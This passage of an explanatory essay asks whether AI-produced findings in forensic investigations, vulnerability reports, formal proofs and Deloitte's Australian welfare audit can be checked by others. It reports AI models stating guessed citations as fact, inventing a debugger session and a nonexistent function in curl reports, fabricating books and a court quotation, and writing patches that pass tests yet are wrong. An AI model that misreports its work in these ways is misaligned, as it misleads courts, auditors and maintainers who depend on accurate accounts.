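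A correct guess can fairly be marked down if it is stated as fact. Human investigators often draw inferences from incomplete records, but a good one might write that in-3 "probably" refers to the bill. Sonnet didn't hedge its answers, and nothing in them distinguished the 22 correct ones from the 4 wrong ones. Luna guessed in the same way but got only 12 of 21 right. A lawyer who received either model's report would see only a list of confident citations.

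Asking both models would not have solved the problem either. In 11 cases without the table, both gave the same correct but unsupported answer. An investigator who treated their agreement as confirmation would still have had no record to show a court.

The table helped both readers. Across all 64 cases with the original identifiers, grounded correctness rose from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. Of the 46 answers that agreed for Sonnet without the table, 24 were supported and 22 were lucky. Scoring only agreement would have suggested that the table hardly mattered.

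With the 13 banking tasks weighted equally, Sonnet improved by about 32 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 51. Luna improved by about 14 points, but its range ran from almost zero to 30, so the benefit to Luna is less certain. Random labels without the table cut Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

Even with the answer available in the table and the original identifiers, each reader got 15 of the 64 cases wrong, for example by adding a record that didn't belong or abstaining when the packet was sufficient.

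In a companion experiment on the same cases, the readers first received only the tool log, and both correctly abstained on the citation question in all 64 cases. Once they had the agent's account but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. Handing over an agent's explanations without the table could therefore do more harm on the citation question than handing over the log alone, because the explanations give readers something to guess from.

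Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searches for the value and looks up the identifiers in the table if there is one. It answered or abstained correctly in all 64 cases in every version. A perfect score was close to guaranteed because the program and the scoring follow the same rules, but the result still shows that this question can be answered without a language model. An examiner could run such a program on a model's report to mark every citation that the supplied records don't support.

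The researchers removed the table themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real systems fail to keep one. The cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Each reader answered each version once, with its extended reasoning switched off, which may have made hasty guesses more common. Even a perfectly recorded citation shows only what the agent listed as its basis, and the agent may have taken the account number from somewhere else.

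### Forty of 42 items on a phone

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), Khatiwala, Addai and Xu tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the image of a Samsung phone from a forensic competition. In the competition's fictional scenario, the phone's owner is a suspect in a car theft ring. Ordinary software converted the image's 2,864 databases to text, and GPT-4 then went through 2,000 rows looking for names, email addresses, searches and similar items. It reported 42 items, of which 40 were correct according to the competition's answers.

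That is about 95 percent, but 42 items are too few to pin down the true rate. If the method is right with probability p each time, the chance of getting at least 40 of 42 right is

p^42 + 42 × p^41 × (1 − p) + 861 × p^40 × (1 − p)^2

where 42 and 861 are the numbers of ways to choose which one or two items are wrong. At p = 0.84 this comes to about 2.7 percent, so a method that errs on one item in six would occasionally do this well. At the other end, a method that is right 99.4 percent of the time would get 40 or fewer about 2.6 percent of the time. Statisticians usually cut off 2.5 percent on each side, which leaves a range of roughly 84 to 99 percent. Even that assumes the errors were independent, although all 42 items came from one phone.

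Khatiwala and colleagues also report that the model found 100 percent of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this figure by assuming that the model missed none.

The "chain-of-custody adherence" score is also 100 percent, which means that every item kept its identifier throughout the process. Each row of data had received an identifier, such as 788492af_messages_42 for row 42 of a table of messages. The two false items kept theirs too, so the score doesn't measure whether an item is correct. Nor does it measure custody in the usual sense, which covers who held the phone and whether anybody altered the data. The first part of the identifier is a shortened hash of the device number, file path and database name. The hash leaves out the row's contents, so somebody could rewrite the message without changing the identifier.

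The identifiers are still useful because a second party can use them to locate the source data. In one of the published examples, the raw row from Snapchat contains the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com. The "refined" value is heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, two letters shorter, and GPT-4 gave it the maximum confidence of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, as another example has the longer spelling in both places. In a real case, an expert could use the identifier to find the original row and check the spelling.

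The possibility arises because the researchers gave the model a job most practitioners would give to a parser. They told it to correct inconsistencies and clean up the values, so the email address in the results is text the model wrote. A deterministic program could have copied the address exactly and left the model to judge whose it was.

After extracting the items, the system linked them to one another, and 4 of its 72 links were wrong. One connected an email address to Twitter although no log supported the connection. Khatiwala and colleagues found these errors by comparing the links with the competition's answers, which an investigator in a real case doesn't have.

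### What benchmarks score

Researchers have also built benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for agents that investigate break-ins. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) contains 57 tables of security logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, which an agent can search with database queries. Each of the 589 test questions gives the agent one security alert as a starting point and asks for a detail connected with another, such as the account an attacker used. The researchers generated the questions from a map of which alerts share accounts, addresses and files, so they know a route from the first alert to the second.

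The scoring gives that route little weight. An agent that submits the right final answer gets 1 point, however it got there. If the answer is wrong, the scoring program checks whether it mentions any of the intermediate steps. The step just before the end is worth 0.4 points, the one before that 0.16, and so on, so an answer that mentions both gets 0.56. Even this partial credit depends on what the agent wrote in its answer, not on the queries it ran. The best average in the published results is 0.606, from Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may well do better.

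There are good reasons for scoring this way. As Wu and colleagues point out, an investigator can reach the same alert by many routes, including some that aren't on their map, and it would be unfair to penalize an agent for taking one of them. Account names and network addresses are also hard to guess without a list of candidates, though Sonnet guessed correctly 22 times out of 26 when the packet offered only a few. A high score on this benchmark would show that an agent often finds the right answer, but not that it can point a second party to the evidence.

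*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 794 cases, and its judge gives credit for an investigation only if the agent produces concrete forensic evidence. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, report that their own agent recognized 97.1 percent of real attacks and dismissed 73.4 percent of false alarms. It therefore failed to dismiss more than a quarter of the false alarms, and that figure would matter much more to an innocent employee. The judge is also a language model, so it may accept a plausible citation without a recorded link, as Luna and Sonnet did.

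Agents also miss evidence, and checking their citations cannot reveal what they missed. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models examined disk snapshots from ten compromised machines, along with alerts from a security product. The models reliably followed up the alerts but struggled to find intrusions that had triggered none. No model found and repaired everything on even one machine. If the laptop agent overlooked a backup log that cleared the employee, her expert would need the whole disk image to find it, because the log would not be among the records the agent cited.

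### Evidentiary standards

Most academic work on agents that investigate pays little attention to whether anyone could challenge the results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found a "near-total absence of engagement with evidentiary standards". No study tracked the origin of its findings well enough for use in court. None kept copies of the online sources its system had read, which was also one of Cybercheck's main faults. More than 20 studies named invented output as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a complete system of this kind. That study reported a rate of 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others can't reproduce.

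The survey mainly covers research on public online sources, where people have less control over the evidence than with a seized laptop. Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies partly by expert judgment, and the study they call central to the field is by the survey's own lead author. Their complaint about record-keeping applies much less to tools such as Mulder and *witness*, whose developers made traceable findings a central aim.

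Those tools have a different shortcoming: hardly anybody has validated them. The subtitle of Lee's article on Protocol SIFT promises "court-admissible evidence", but a SANS Institute notice about the same project states that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness or for use in criminal or civil proceedings, and that it is not admissible in court. Neither statement settles the matter, because a judge decides admissibility. A judge applying Daubert would ask how often the agent errs, and three runs on one practice case with 20 facts are too few to estimate that reliably.

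## AI-written vulnerability reports: findings that can be tested by running them

An agent's error rate matters much less when the finding is a software flaw. If an AI system reports that a program crashes when it opens a certain file, anyone with the program and the file can check whether it does.

People send such findings to a program's maintainers in vulnerability reports. The reporter claims that the program contains a mistake an attacker could exploit, and usually names the version, the faulty code, the conditions that trigger the mistake and the harm it could do. To check the claim, the maintainers read the code, try to reproduce the failure, and judge whether the harm is plausible.

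A small C program that greets people by name might set aside 8 bytes of memory for the name and copy in whatever the user types. "Ann" fits, but "Bartholomew" takes 12 bytes, 11 for its letters and one that C adds to mark the end. The last 4 bytes land in memory that the program may be using for something else. The greeting may still appear as normal, in which case nobody notices the error.

A maintainer can expose the mistake with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. Compiling the program with the detector adds a check to each read and write and leaves a forbidden zone around each block of memory. When the program writes past the eighth byte, the detector stops it and prints the line of code responsible.

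The reporter only has to send what engineers call a reproducer, which here is the name "Bartholomew", the program's version and the command to run. The maintainer can try it in a minute, and it makes no difference whether a person, a language model or a random-number generator came up with the name. Defendants in the Cybercheck cases never had the evidence or the means to repeat the work. Both are easy to provide here because that version of the program stays the same and the tools are free.

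### curl and its bug bounty

curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates in *a CVE dispute* that it has around thirty billion installations. In April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), it started paying people who reported real vulnerabilities through the platform HackerOne.

Checking the reports was slow even before their number peaked. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers.

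Many of the reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October 2026 talk, examines one that blamed a function that doesn't exist. The report also contained a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, including the contents of the processor's registers. The session was fabricated, and the crash it showed never happened.

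A printed crash is only someone's account of a test, even though it looks like evidence. If the reporter had been required to send a reproducer, the maintainers would have run it, seen nothing happen and dismissed the report. Instead, they had to search the code for a function that didn't exist.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

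The curl project did not object to AI-assisted reports that were correct. By then Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A maintainer who rejected every report that looked machine-written would have rejected those too.

### Better reports and more work

The fabrications stopped within weeks. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. It is hard to say how much the end of the bounty contributed, because the models were improving at the same time.

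In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by October the fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the previous few months involved AI. Building a reproducer used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job, but he says it now takes "a prompt or two". Reporters rarely name the model they used, and he doesn't care. A maintainer who can run the reproducer has little reason to ask where it came from, whereas in *Matter of Weber* the use of Copilot was itself an issue.

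The best of these reports arrived on 15 September 2026. Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, had found a way for a malicious server to corrupt curl's memory during an upload. Tong supplied a complete software environment in which the maintainers could reproduce the corruption, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time. The project brought its next release forward by two weeks to ship the fix.

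Reports of this quality take longer to check than poor ones. A maintainer can dismiss a claim about a nonexistent function after searching for it, but several people may spend days on a real crash with debatable consequences. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The vendor has its own reasons for publishing such a figure, but curl's maintainers usually need more than half an hour.

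In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers later summed up the month as "fine" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). During that month, however, anyone with a valid finding could not report it to the project.

Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on the code-hosting site GitHub, where volunteers can help to assess them (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg, 2026). Only high and critical flaws stay private. curl still had a backlog after the change. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026, 19 vulnerabilities were waiting for publication with the next release, and curl had put off looking at 25 new findings until afterwards.

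### The AI Cyber Challenge

A reporter who sent curl a fabricated vulnerability report risked losing an account at worst. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition that shifted some of the burden of false findings back to whoever produced them.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs, including curl, for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in these programs. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system earned up to 2 points for finding a flaw, but only if it submitted an input that made the program fail when the organizers ran it. A working patch earned up to 6 points. Systems could submit a patch without such an input, but the organizers tested every patch against the inputs that all the teams had found.

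Wrong submissions reduced a team's score. The organizers multiplied its points on each program by a factor that depended on r, the share of its submissions that were accurate. The figures that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90 percent accuracy lost almost no points. At 50 percent accuracy, a team lost about 6 percent of its points, and at 40 percent, about 13 percent. Fewer than a third of the patches from the team Theori were accurate, and its penalties totaled 16.3 points. Without penalties, Theori would have finished second instead of third and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

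Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by a later count from Zhang and colleagues. Fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on many mutated inputs and needs no language model, could find 34 of the planted flaws, so they weren't especially hard to find.

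The final also showed that a reproducer's failure to trigger a flaw proves very little. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded valid evidence. Another flaw was an arithmetic overflow that AddressSanitizer doesn't check for, so systems needed a different detector to catch it.

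The organizers gave the systems 13 alerts from code-scanning software, 5 of them false, and asked which were valid. Three teams relied mainly on reproducers and endorsed an alert if they had a crash to match it, so they had no way to reject the false ones. Team Atlanta, the competition's winner, endorsed two false alerts after matching them to unrelated crashes. Two other teams had a language model judge the alerts and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

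### Forty-five findings, five vulnerabilities

After Tong's report, curl signed up for the program behind it, in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, with a written report and a reproducer for each. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
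|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner had therefore found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases, and had correctly called it a vulnerability in 5. Earlier in the year, about 43 percent of the reports curl received were ordinary bugs. A review in June had produced a similar result. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, listed 22 issues, and curl treated one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

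The 11 percent depends partly on policy. curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the 45 reports a year earlier. The maintainers are also judging their own software, and each vulnerability they accept means more work for them before the next release. But all 45 reports are public, and under the rules in *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), anyone can object to a rating. The maintainers may reassess it if the argument is convincing.

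In the finding that was completely wrong, the scanner reported curl's safe behavior as a flaw and proposed a patch that would have introduced the reported vulnerability. Running a program shows how it behaves, but someone still has to know which behavior is safe.

### What a crash leaves open

Suppose the greeting program gets its names from a web form that accepts at most seven letters. A tester who enters "Bartholomew" directly into the copying function will see a real crash, but no visitor can cause it if every name has to pass through the form. Testing the function alone can't establish whether a visitor could cause the crash, because that depends on the rest of the system.

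curl had a dispute of this kind over a bug in how it checks a website's certificate. The bug mattered only if the address began with a dot, as in ".example.com", which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. An attacker would have needed some other way of making the name work, probably through access to the victim's own machine. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 and added a test for it, but they declined to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

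The reporter appealed to MITRE, the American nonprofit that operates the catalogue. MITRE asked the curl project for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, then sided with the project. Both sides accepted that the bug was real but disagreed about whether an attacker could realistically reach it, which a rerun would not have settled.

Stenberg observes that AI systems tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and he takes this as a sign that many of these problems matter less. That is sensible for ordinary bugs but weaker as an argument about security, because attackers look for inputs that normal users never try. For security, it is better to ask whether an attacker could create the conditions that trigger the problem.

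That question also determines how severely a flaw is rated. The maintainers rated Tong's flaw high instead of critical, even though the reproducer showed a server running its own code on the victim's machine. The victim would have to be uploading a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker would need details that differ between systems. The maintainers thought a crash was much more likely than a takeover. curl's disclosure policy lists the factors they weigh but avoids numerical scores, and other organizations publish their own ratings of the same flaws.

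A patch can also pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, a patch that made the greeting program reject every name longer than three letters would stop the crash. Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents write patches for the competition's flaws and kept those that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests. Experts then judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong, and 26 of the other's 57. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The agents used models from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. For each agent, the model fees were less than $225 and the expert review took a person-week.

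### Proving that a flaw is absent

The greeting program may still have a flaw even if no test crashes it, because nobody can try every input. There are nearly 4 quadrillion possible names of up to 11 lowercase letters, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 120 years.

A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs at once. The programmer states a property, such as "the program never writes outside the memory it has set aside", and derives it step by step from the code and some stated assumptions. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. As with a reproducer, a second party can run the checker without having to trust whoever wrote the proof.

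Proofs like this used to take a lot of expert labor. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

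If the checker accepts a proof, a skeptic should examine the statement that was proved, since there is little point in arguing about the steps. One of the results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at the same time, or other ways a real application may call the library.

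The property may also be too narrow. A program that is free of memory errors can still address a user by the wrong name or accept a certificate it should refuse. The checker also won't detect a mistake in the property itself. Someone who, like the scanner, confused safe and unsafe behavior in curl could specify the unsafe behavior as the property, change the code to match, and obtain a valid proof that curl always behaves that way.

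Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs cover the repaired versions and not the copies people had already installed.

A defender of the software can answer most of these objections by proving more, for instance by raising the size limit or adding threads. The two sides then argue about specific sentences that both can read, which puts them in a far better position than Mendoza's lawyer. But they need someone who understands both the formal statement and how people use the software, and few people do.

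### Past intrusions

A maintainer can reproduce a bug, but no one can rerun a past intrusion to check what happened. Suppose a company reports that a thief used the greeting program's flaw last March to steal its customer list. Typing "Bartholomew" into the March version would confirm that the flaw existed. A proof that a later version is safe would have no bearing on the theft. To find out whether anyone used the flaw, and who did, an investigator has to reconstruct events from the surviving logs and disk images. Similarly, the employee's expert could copy the price list to a USB stick to learn what traces a copy leaves, but that wouldn't show whether anyone made one on 14 January.

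## Deloitte's Australian welfare report: checking AI-assisted audit work

Auditors also investigate past events that nobody can rerun. Readers of an audit report see the conclusions and perhaps some references, but most of the evidence, such as interview notes, documents and test results, stays in the auditor's private file, known as the working papers. In 2025, outsiders found serious errors in a report by the accounting firm Deloitte by checking only its references and quotations.

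The report was about Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalizes jobseekers on welfare when they miss appointments or other required tasks. In December 2024 the government's employment department hired Deloitte to assess whether the system followed the law and government policy. The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In its final report of 4 July 2025, Deloitte found that the department could not trace the rules in its software back to the laws behind them, and declined to give assurance that the system worked properly.

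Storyboard18 credits Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, with identifying the errors. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about several of them. According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Five days later, the journalist asked about the 2019 Amato case, which concerned automated welfare debts. Deloitte had attributed a quotation to a "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, and the orders contained neither those paragraphs nor the quotation.

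Anyone with a library catalogue and the public court orders could have found these errors. Days before the report was due, the department sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, mostly broken links and missing page numbers. The department apparently hadn't checked whether the cited works existed. A second set of emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contains this list and Deloitte's first explanation, that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

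Deloitte's replacement references make that explanation hard to believe. Six footnotes had cited different pages of one nonexistent Crawford book, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same chapter by Crawford and two co-authors. It also replaced an invented article about regulating behavior with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If Deloitte's staff had taken these claims from sources, they could have named those sources. More likely, they wrote the claims first and added references afterwards.

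### Two uses of AI

Deloitte gave a fuller account in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) released. It said it had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the employment department's consent, to analyze the welfare system's code. Just before delivering the report, its staff had also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of the Amato case and complete draft citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

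Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that reviewers should treat AI-assisted work as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. Deloitte's training already told staff to check all AI output against the sources. The comparison with an intern is imperfect, because an intern is unlikely to invent a book by a real scholar and add page numbers, and a reviewer can ask her where she found it.

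In the same letter, Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked it to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the contract. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, as Paoli (2025) reported in October.

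Deloitte delivered a corrected version, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on 26 September. Deloitte disclosed in the methodology section that a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had helped with the code analysis. The note on the corrections mentioned wrong citations and errors in the Amato summary, but not that AI had caused them.

### Which findings survive without the false sources

Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. According to DigiconAsia, department officials agreed about the recommendations, but Rudge disputed this. A claim with an invented reference may still be true, so a fairer test is to remove the false sources and see what evidence is left for each finding.

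Some of the report's findings do not depend on Deloitte's work. The report describes three software faults that harmed 1,326 jobseekers, but the department had already announced them in February 2025. It had also repaid more than A$1.2 million, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a separate failure, in which 964 people automatically lost their income support although a 2022 change in the law required someone to consider their circumstances first. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, Austaxpolicy reports. This evidence makes Deloitte's overall picture more plausible but doesn't confirm its analysis of the code.

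A narrower version of the point about Amato is also correct. Justice Davies noted that the decision-maker had no material that could support the conclusion that Amato owed a debt. The invented quotation turned this into a general rule that officials may never reduce anyone's entitlements on an unsupported assumption.

Deloitte's main finding was that no document linked the law to the software. Deloitte based this on interviews with officials and the files they supplied. The department could have refuted the finding by producing such a document, and had good reason to because the finding embarrassed it. The department produced none, which is decent evidence that Deloitte was right.

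The detailed analysis of the code is much harder to assess. Deloitte compared 368 of the system's rules with the law, policy and code, and judged 83 fully met, 192 partially met and 62 not met. For the other 31 it found "no evidence" either way. An appendix lists each rule with its verdict, but doesn't cite the lines of code behind the verdicts or identify which verdicts the GPT-4o tool contributed to. Deloitte warned that the comparison was partly subjective.

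One of the rules says that jobseekers waiting for an interview about whether they can meet their requirements should receive no new penalty points until the interview is over. Deloitte's verdict on this rule was "No Evidence". Readers can't tell from the appendix whether the code for the rule is missing or whether Deloitte's staff or the AI tool overlooked it. If it is missing, the system may be penalizing people wrongly, but if it was overlooked, the system may be working correctly.

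Outside readers can see at least one contradiction in the September version. Deloitte states that the system has no controls to support manual handling of cases, but elsewhere in the report, in summarizing a document labeled ED101, it mentions "some business rules that act as controls and/or in-built safety measures" for that purpose. There may be an innocent explanation, but only someone with access to ED101 can check.

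Weak claims can also have genuine references. Deloitte wrote that the system handled more than 99.9 percent of cases without an identified error, and compared this favorably with human error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent, citing research on spreadsheets. But two of the faults had gone unnoticed for more than five years, so the real number of errors may be far higher than the number identified. Department staff marked the footnote for the human error rates "Accurate" because they were checking references, not arguments.

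They gave the same mark to references to Deloitte's interview records, noting that these were "held on file and not publicly available". Identifiers such as MR05 for an interview or ED6 for a document resemble the record numbers in a forensic agent's report, but outsiders cannot see the records they refer to. Outsiders could therefore catch the errors that undisclosed AI use introduced into the citations and the Amato summary, but could not check the approved use, which contributed to a substantive finding.

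Deloitte commissioned what it called an independent review of the report, under its own chief risk officer, and delivered the September version after that review. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

### The experienced-auditor test

The audit profession has a test for whether someone else can check an audit file. The US version is in AS 1215, *Audit Documentation*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The working papers must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. They must also identify who did and who reviewed the work, and when.

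This experienced auditor is an imaginary reader, like the outsider in the British police guide who should be able to repeat an investigator's steps. AS 1215 requires only that the auditor can understand the work, although good records often make it possible for her to repeat it too.

ISA 230, the international standard, has almost the same test but expressly adds the significant professional judgments behind the conclusions. Both standards require auditors to record information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, and under both, an auditor cannot make up for an incomplete file with a spoken explanation alone. If ISA 230 had applied to Deloitte's review, and the point about manual controls had counted as significant, the team would have had to explain in the file how it dealt with ED101.

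Although Deloitte called its work an "assurance review", it stated in the report that it had not followed Australia's auditing and assurance standards. It may still have kept excellent records of the work, but those standards did not require it to.

AS 1215 requires auditors to keep the audit file for seven years, while ISA 230 suggests at least five. A hosted language model may be gone by then, so an auditor who uses one should save its output. ISA 230 also lets auditors leave out superseded drafts. If an auditor edits an AI tool's analysis, the firm might treat the original as a superseded draft and discard it. A reviewer then couldn't tell what the tool wrote from what the auditor changed, the same problem a defense lawyer has without Draft One's first draft.

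### Forty entries out of 100,000

Suppose an auditor runs an AI tool on a company's ledger of 100,000 entries, and it flags 40 as suspicious. She investigates them, finds an innocent explanation for each, and concludes that the ledger shows no sign of fraud. Neither standard has a checklist for AI tools, but an experienced auditor would need roughly the following to understand that conclusion.

For the 40 flagged entries:

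- the number, date and amount of each entry, and the score or reason the tool gave for flagging it
- the invoices, contracts or emails the auditor examined, and how they explained the entry
- who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

For the 99,960 unflagged entries:

- proof that the tool received the whole ledger, such as a count and a total that match the company's accounts
- the tool's version, settings and threshold for flagging, with the scores of the entries it passed over
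- results from tests on known errors, which indicate how many suspicious entries it misses
- any other checks that covered these entries, and what they found.

Auditors have always left most entries unexamined. AS 1215 lets them describe some selections briefly, such as "all checks over $10,000 in October's payment records," because anyone with those records can repeat the selection. A description such as "all entries the model flagged as suspicious" is adequate only if the audit file also contains the scores or the firm keeps the model.

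The unflagged entries matter more to the conclusion, because an entry that conceals fraud and looks ordinary to the tool will be among them. The auditor could check a random sample. If K of the N unflagged entries are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about

(1 − n/N)^K

If 1,000 of the 99,960 entries were bad, a sample of 300 would still have a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. To limit the chance of missing 40 bad entries to 5 percent, she would have to check about 7,200. Planting known errors in a copy of the ledger and counting how many the tool finds would probably take less work, though real fraudsters may hide their entries better than she does.

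An auditor does not certify each of the 99,960 entries. She gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and she also confirms bank balances, counts stock and tests the company's controls. But if she cites the tool in the audit file as a reason for doing less of that other work, she has to show there why she could rely on it.

### Regulators' rules on AI in audit

In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which cover tools like this one. If auditors use criteria to select items for investigation, they must consider whether those items indicate a misstatement, a weak control or a risk they had not identified. They must also assess the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside and gave them. AS 1215 is still the main standard for what auditors must document.

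The amendments apply to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The first full years they cover end in mid-December 2026, so inspectors have not yet been able to examine a completed full-year audit that had to comply.

In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI in audit that works through a hypothetical tool and explains what auditors should document. The FRC also reviewed how the six largest British firms, including Deloitte, approve automated tools before auditors may use them, and found that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm will struggle to supply the evidence about missed errors needed in the ledger example. Lawyers have faced the same lack of evidence when prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software.

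### Who can see the working papers

The people with the most reason to dispute an audit finding usually have the least access to the file behind it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Its own records and what the auditor reports to it; the working papers only if the auditor agrees | Dispute a finding before the report comes out, or change auditors |
| A reviewing partner outside the audit team | The working papers | Refuse to approve the report |
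| The regulator | The working papers | Criticize or penalize the firm |
| A court | Whatever it orders the parties to produce | Award damages |
| An investor or member of the public | The published report | Complain to the regulator, or sue |

There are good reasons for this secrecy. Working papers contain salaries, customer lists and legal advice, and clients might tell their auditors less if competitors could read the papers. A dishonest manager who knew exactly which entries the auditor's tool flags could also keep fraudulent entries below its threshold.

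These reasons justify keeping the file from the public but not from everyone. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court refused to give an accounting firm's working papers special protection from the tax authorities. Courts can also use a protective order to limit who reads such papers, as the New Jersey judges did for TrueAllele's source code. But an investor has to start a lawsuit before she can seek the papers, and the PCAOB's inspection reports help her little because they don't name the companies whose audits were deficient.

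Deloitte's client was an Australian government department, so outsiders obtained the letters about AI and the refund under freedom-of-information law. The two releases do not include the interview notes or the output of the code-analysis tool.

Deloitte wrote its report solely for the Australian government and accepted no duty of care to anyone else. ACOSS, the country's main welfare advocacy group, still relied on it to call for an end to payment suspensions in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. A jobseeker who received penalty points while waiting for her interview might also want to rely on it. She can show a tribunal that Deloitte found "No Evidence" of the rule that should have protected her, but she can't find out where Deloitte or its AI tool looked for it.

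## Rule 707 and the Horizon cases: who must show that the machine is reliable

If neither side in a trial can establish whether a machine's finding is right, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Missing records count against the party relying on the machine if that party must show that it works. If the opponent must show that it doesn't work, missing records can help convict someone who never had access to them.

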